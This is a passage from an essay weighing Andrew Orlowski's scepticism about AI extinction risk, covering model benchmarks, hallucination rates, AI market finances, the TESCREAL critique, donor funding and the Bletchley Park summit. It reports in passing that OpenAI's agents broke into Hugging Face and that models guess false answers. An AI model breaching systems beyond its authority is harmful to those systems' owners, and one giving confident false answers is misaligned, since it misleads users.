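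In 2022 Marcus listed mathematics and logic among ChatGPT's weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Faisal also mentions an OpenAI proof concerning the forced Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Nobody had proved these results before, so the models had no finished proof to imitate. "Pastiche" no longer adequately describes what they produce, whether or not they understand anything.

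But anyone with the training can check a proof, and often a computer can too. A model can therefore fail many times and keep the one attempt that works, like the agent with 20 tries. Breaking into a computer is similar, because the attacker soon knows whether it has worked. Most plans in the wider world can't be tested this way, and Marcus now sees the limit in roughly the same place. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found the model impressive but called the robustness of its new abilities "THE key question", and he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended, real-world tasks. ARC Prize does not regard the score on its games as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals.

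The models still make things up, some of them often. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, defines a model's hallucination rate as how often it guesses instead of admitting ignorance when it cannot answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from late October, put it at 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. The rate excludes questions the model answers correctly. A model that knew 80 answers out of 100 and had a rate of 59 per cent would give about 12 false answers and admit ignorance on the other 8.

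Hallucination rates across the four models range from 4 to 59 per cent, so frequent hallucination does not seem inevitable in language models. Even so, the model with the highest rate, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. Orlowski was right that models would keep inventing facts, but wrong to treat this as a sign that they could do little else.

### The bubble that was to burst in 2026

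In a January 2026 essay in spiked, Orlowski extended his argument to finance. He wrote that businesses had tried AI and found that it did not work, so the bubble would "almost certainly burst" that year. He added that AI companies were propping one another up with circular deals, and he expected "spectacular" fallout. An unsigned Daily Telegraph article from July 2024, probably his, had already cited a range of large companies that found AI too error-prone to be useful.

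He had a point about the finances. Shares tied to AI fell sharply in the autumn. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reports that the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 per cent on 5 November, to about 12 per cent below its October record. Chip shares lost about a quarter of their value over October and November. The Bank of England, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026), called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which is very close to Orlowski's complaint. But on 4 December the Nasdaq was only slightly lower than a month earlier. The fall was serious but hardly spectacular, and unless the market crashes in the last weeks of the year, his forecast will have been wrong about the date.

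The reason he gave for it has held up less well. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, about 12 times the figure a year earlier. OpenAI took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as the year before, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Customers rarely increase their spending this fast on something that does not work. This growth does not show that the companies can make a profit, since OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue.

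Even a real crash would not show whether AI is dangerous. Share prices depend on the profits that investors expect, while the danger depends on what AI can do and what people let it control. The Nasdaq lost more than three quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, and the internet kept growing. In his own essay, Orlowski praised China's DeepSeek for building a language model at a fraction of the American cost. If cheaper rivals like DeepSeek ruined the American companies, investors would lose a fortune while capable AI spread further. A crash would still affect the risk, but it is unclear whether it would raise or lower it. Companies short of money might lay off safety researchers, but they would probably also train fewer large models, which would give safety research more time.

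## Is fear of AI extinction a religious belief backed by rich donors?

Orlowski believes AI is limited, and he attributes the fear of it among many educated people to religion, status and money. In December 2023 he wrote that optimists and pessimists about AI share an "eschatological certainty", the kind that believers have about the end of the world. Both expect a godlike AGI sooner or later, and they disagree only about how likely it is to malfunction and destroy humanity.

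Orlowski argued that people take up this faith because it raises their standing. He called speculation about killer AI "QAnon for posh people", after the American conspiracy theory whose followers expect the mass arrest of paedophile politicians. He said people in both groups gain status by making mad predictions with great confidence. A Whitehall insider told him that anyone who questioned AI's progress would have no career in government. Orlowski also thought the subject let politicians avoid problems they could not solve, such as broken public services.

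The money came from effective altruists, mainly the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, a crypto billionaire later convicted of fraud. Orlowski says they made obscure subcultures respectable and paid for dozens of political advisers in the US Senate, the British government and the Labour Party.

Orlowski repeated the QAnon line on 3 December 2026, in spiked's *Andy the NPC is clueless about AI* (2026), after the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had warned of a "tipping point" in AI. The technology writer Cory Doctorow (2026) explains the fear in a similar way in *LLMs are real, AI is fake*. He blames the culture of the AI companies, whose staff, he says, have scared themselves like children holding torches under their chins. He thinks this is how a company can hire salespeople while worrying that its product has "a 10% chance of ending humanity".

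### TESCREAL and the apocalypse

Orlowski's name for the believers is TESCREAL, an acronym coined by the philosopher Émile P Torres and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. It covers seven overlapping movements:

- transhumanism, the wish to improve human bodies and minds through technology
- extropianism, an optimistic form of transhumanism that grew up in California
- singularitarianism, the expectation that machines will overtake human intelligence and transform the world
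- cosmism, the hope of spreading intelligence through space
- rationalism, here meaning an online community that tries to reason better and has long worried about AI
- effective altruism
- longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority

The label fits Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whom Orlowski mentions most often. According to the philosopher Alice Crary (2026), Bostrom joined an Extropian email list as a graduate student, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and coined the term "existential risk" in 2002.

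Orlowski's description fits Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio much less well, since both spent decades building neural networks before they raised the alarm. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio says he had known some of the arguments for a while without taking them seriously. After trying ChatGPT, he realised that the field was moving faster than he had expected, and he began to think about his grandchild's future. He says that emotion changed his mind, "love, not fear", so Orlowski could fairly call it a conversion, though it began with Bengio's own use of the technology.

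People who want faster AI use the word "cult" too. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* recalls that the investor Marc Andreessen attacked the AI-risk "cult" for holding back a future in which humanity could reach for the stars, and it treats this backlash as a budding religion as well. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* replies to Torres that atheists have long looked for meaning in improving the world, which is "not especially sinister". That is a fair defence of hoping for a better future, but it does not address how extinction warnings resemble prophecies of doom.

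Scholars of religion noticed that resemblance long before ChatGPT. In his 2008 article "Apocalyptic AI", Robert Geraci wrote about the promises of paradise in books by the futurist Ray Kurzweil and by Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose paradox Orlowski had cited to the Lords. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot (2026) applies the comparison to the warnings, and finds the same six stages in AI doom as in millenarianism, the belief that the present world will soon end in catastrophe, salvation or both. The stages are a flawed world, a prophecy, a period of trials, near destruction, a rescuer, and the utopia the rescuer brings. In the AI version, the trials include mass unemployment, and the rescuer is the researcher who makes superintelligence safe.

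Thelot's conclusion that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties does not follow, because a true warning can fit the same pattern as a false one. One of Thelot's own illustrations is an asteroid that scientists divert at the last second, and an astronomer who had found a real asteroid heading for Earth would tell much the same story. The pattern also fits only if the beliefs of different people are combined, since those who expect extinction do not usually expect paradise to follow.

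The "certainty" Orlowski describes is easier to test, and it is mostly absent among AI researchers. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. Overall, respondents put the chance of machines outperforming people at every task at 10 per cent by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Yet 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Hinton has put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent.

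The survey does not measure the danger. Only about 15 per cent of those invited took part, and AI Impacts, the group behind it, has received money from effective altruist donors. But its respondents are hard to describe as a sect with a single creed.

### What the donors paid for

Orlowski's figures for the donors' money come from other people, and some need correcting. In 2023 he took a figure of $500 million from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an author critical of the AI-risk movement. By February 2026 her estimate had reached $1.5 billion, which he cites in *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots* (Orlowski, 2026). He compares this total with the $25 billion the world spends on cancer research each year. He admits that the AI figure is far smaller, but it also covers many years of spending rather than one. At its recent rate, Anthropic alone takes in $1.5 billion in about eight days.

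He also wrote in November 2023 that donors aligned with effective altruism had $46 billion at their disposal and gave away one per cent of it a year. The estimate dated from 2021 and included Bankman-Fried's fortune, which had since collapsed. Even if the estimate were still accurate, one per cent would be $460 million a year for all the movement's causes, including global health and animal welfare.

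The belief is also older than most of the money. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Orlowski gives as an example of bought respectability, opened in 2005, several years before effective altruism had a name. He also notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom he calls the founding father of AI doom-mongering, was interested in the subject before the movement existed. The more plausible version of his claim is that the donors made a minor belief far more influential.

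In 2025 David Sacks, then the Trump administration's adviser on AI, went further and accused Open Philanthropy of buying a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI (Fortune, 2025). He cited a poll as evidence. In it, 83 per cent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with only 39 per cent in the United States. The poll cannot show what effect the donations had, because the two countries differ in so many other ways.

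Better evidence comes from inside the movement. In 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's own institute, said he wanted the arguments "much more well analysed" before he would urge people to switch to the cause. Those arguments had already redirected millions of dollars and many careers. He still supported expanding the field. His doubts support Orlowski's suspicion that funding grew faster than the arguments justified, but 80,000 Hours is an effective altruist organisation, and a cult would be unlikely to publicise such doubts.

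Orlowski's moral complaint is that longtermists care too little about people alive today. He says Bostrom called past catastrophes mere ripples "compared to existential risks like AI". In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom grants that these catastrophes are tragic for the people affected, but writes that even the worst are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. The passage does not compare them with existential risks or mention AI. But Bostrom adds that they have not significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness, so Orlowski could have made his complaint without the altered quotation.

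The reasoning Orlowski dislikes multiplies a change in the chance of extinction by the number of lives at stake. Suppose a project lowers that chance by one in a million. It saves 8,000 lives on average if we count only the 8 billion people now alive, but about 100 million if we also count 100 trillion possible future people. On the second count, it looks better than a project certain to save a million people today. Many people find that conclusion repugnant, but they can reject it and still worry about AI, because a one per cent chance of extinction already amounts to 80 million expected deaths among people now alive.

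### Clifford, Sunak and Bletchley Park

Orlowski's main example of a government taken in by extinction warnings is Britain in 2023. He wrote that Matt Clifford, an adviser to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had warned in June that there were "two years to save the world" from AI. According to The Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023), Clifford told TalkTV that within two years AI could help people make biological weapons or launch cyberattacks that "could kill many humans – not all humans". He said the prediction that computers would surpass human intelligence in two years was at the "bullish end of the spectrum". Asked for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he said, "I think it is not zero."

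The phrase about saving the world is the Verdict reporter's summary, not Clifford's words. Verdict also reports that he put the chance of extinction at "zero", which conflicts with the fuller quotation. According to the IET, the engineers' professional body, Clifford later said the headlines did not reflect his views. Orlowski was right that the story was sensational, but he blamed Clifford for that.

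Sunak did compare the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Orlowski reports. Sunak also said people should not be alarmist, and a newspaper mocked the combination. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, quotes the newspaper's headline in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* and thinks Sunak's message faltered on this point.

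Martin attended the first day of the summit that Sunak held at Bletchley Park in November. He writes that "doomer-ism" dominated some of the discussions, "but by no means all". Meta sent its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, to argue the optimists' case. In summaries published by the UK government (2023), the chairs of the discussions concluded that current models posed no existential risk, and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system able to escape human control. They thought the evidence too thin to rule out a threat from future systems, a position far short of religious certainty that the world will end.

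A week later Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that AI was "not a doom and gloom story" and that the risk from existing models was relatively low (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). He agreed that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk, but one session covered bias, and officials there showed that a model gave less ambitious advice to people who seemed working class. Twenty-eight countries signed the summit's declaration, which was not binding. Nine companies also made a non-binding agreement to let governments test new models for the most extreme dangers before release.

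Effective altruists did have influence in Whitehall. Byline Times (2023) found some of them on the government's Frontier AI taskforce, and Orlowski cites a Politico report that sympathetic advisers had made existential risk a higher priority. But the taskforce's advisers also included the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising GP.

The government also moved on from the fear quickly, which would be unlikely if it had been in the grip of a doomsday cult. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. In November 2024 he was the guest at the meeting where Keir Starmer's cabinet agreed its commitment to AI, according to the New Statesman (2026).

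By the end of 2026 the fear had returned. Burnham told MPs that he had needed persuading to appoint an AI minister to the cabinet, and that he was struck by how much more prominent the issue had become in his four months in office. Orlowski thinks Burnham "caught the doom bug". But those four months began at about the time OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so politicians may have been reacting to events. Lobbying probably helped too. In *We are closer to AI extinction than we think* (The Spectator Australia, 2026), the campaign group ControlAI says more than a hundred parliamentarians have backed its statement on extinction risk. It also warns that if governments fail to act, there "won't even be anyone left to blame", language that makes it easy to compare such campaigners to prophets of doom.

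### Does it matter where a belief comes from?

Nobody who works on AI risk seems to have answered Orlowski by name, but several have replied to the same arguments from other people. In 2016 the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk mocking the fear of superintelligence, partly because of the kind of people who held it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) that surface appearances are useful "only to a point". A person can come to a true belief through vanity, or hold it because they are paid to, so finding out whether it is true requires examining the argument itself. The institute added that appearances were not so bad anyway, and listed respected researchers who took the problem seriously, including Hinton.

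Bengio has replied at greater length. *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, published in 2024, addresses the objection, among others, that worrying about AI is like Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that even a slight chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God, and critics say the fear of extinction relies on the same trick. Bengio answers that the probabilities are not tiny. An earlier piece, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, proposes averaging the estimates of many experts. If nine experts out of ten thought a catastrophe impossible and the tenth gave it a 50 per cent chance, the average would be 5 per cent, even though none of them was certain it would happen. A weakness of this method is that experts may have little basis for any number.

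Toby Young, a conservative commentator, made a case much like Orlowski's in *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria*, published in The Spectator Australia on 23 May 2026. He calls the fear an "elite boondoggle" that satisfies the educated classes' appetite for "secular millenarianism" and gives them jobs on committees and in thinktanks. The New World replied by contrasting Young, a former Sun on Sunday columnist, with Mo Gawdat, the former Google executive Young was mocking. That reply repeats Young's mistake, since neither man's career shows whether AI is dangerous.

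Young made one testable argument, that companies need no extra regulation to make them careful because a rogue chatbot that escaped from their laboratories would destroy their businesses. OpenAI is still in business, although its agents broke into Hugging Face less than two months after he wrote this.

Young also points to failed prophecies, such as Al Gore's prediction that Arctic summer ice would be gone by 2014. Thelot mentions a list of more than 200 predicted apocalypses. These failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but they are weaker evidence against extinction risk than they seem. Anyone alive to read a list of predicted extinctions will find that they all failed, however large the risks were. ControlAI instead picks predictions that proved right, recalling that Winston Churchill wrote about the power of nuclear fusion in 1931 and that epidemiologists raised the alarm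 about covid in February 2020. Because these examples were also chosen for how they turned out, they are no better a guide than the failures.

Orlowski's social argument is more useful for deciding how much attention the risk should get. Martin says that in his own field, governments a decade or two ago worried in good faith about a "Cyber 9/11". They focused on a threat that turned out to be close to non-existent and neglected the ordinary software flaws that let criminals steal data on an industrial scale. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, believes something similar happened in 2023, when existential risk often drew attention away from harms that AI companies were already causing.

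Someone can make this criticism and still think extinction is possible, because donors and fashion can distort priorities even when a danger is real. The three academics whom Schneier quoted on the extinction statement argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that extreme risks should be part of the conversation but should not dominate it. They doubted that a society unwilling to deal with existing AI risks would manage future ones any better. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), Loi, Müller and Spielkamp likewise say they take long-term risks seriously but object to letting extreme hopes and fears drive the debate.
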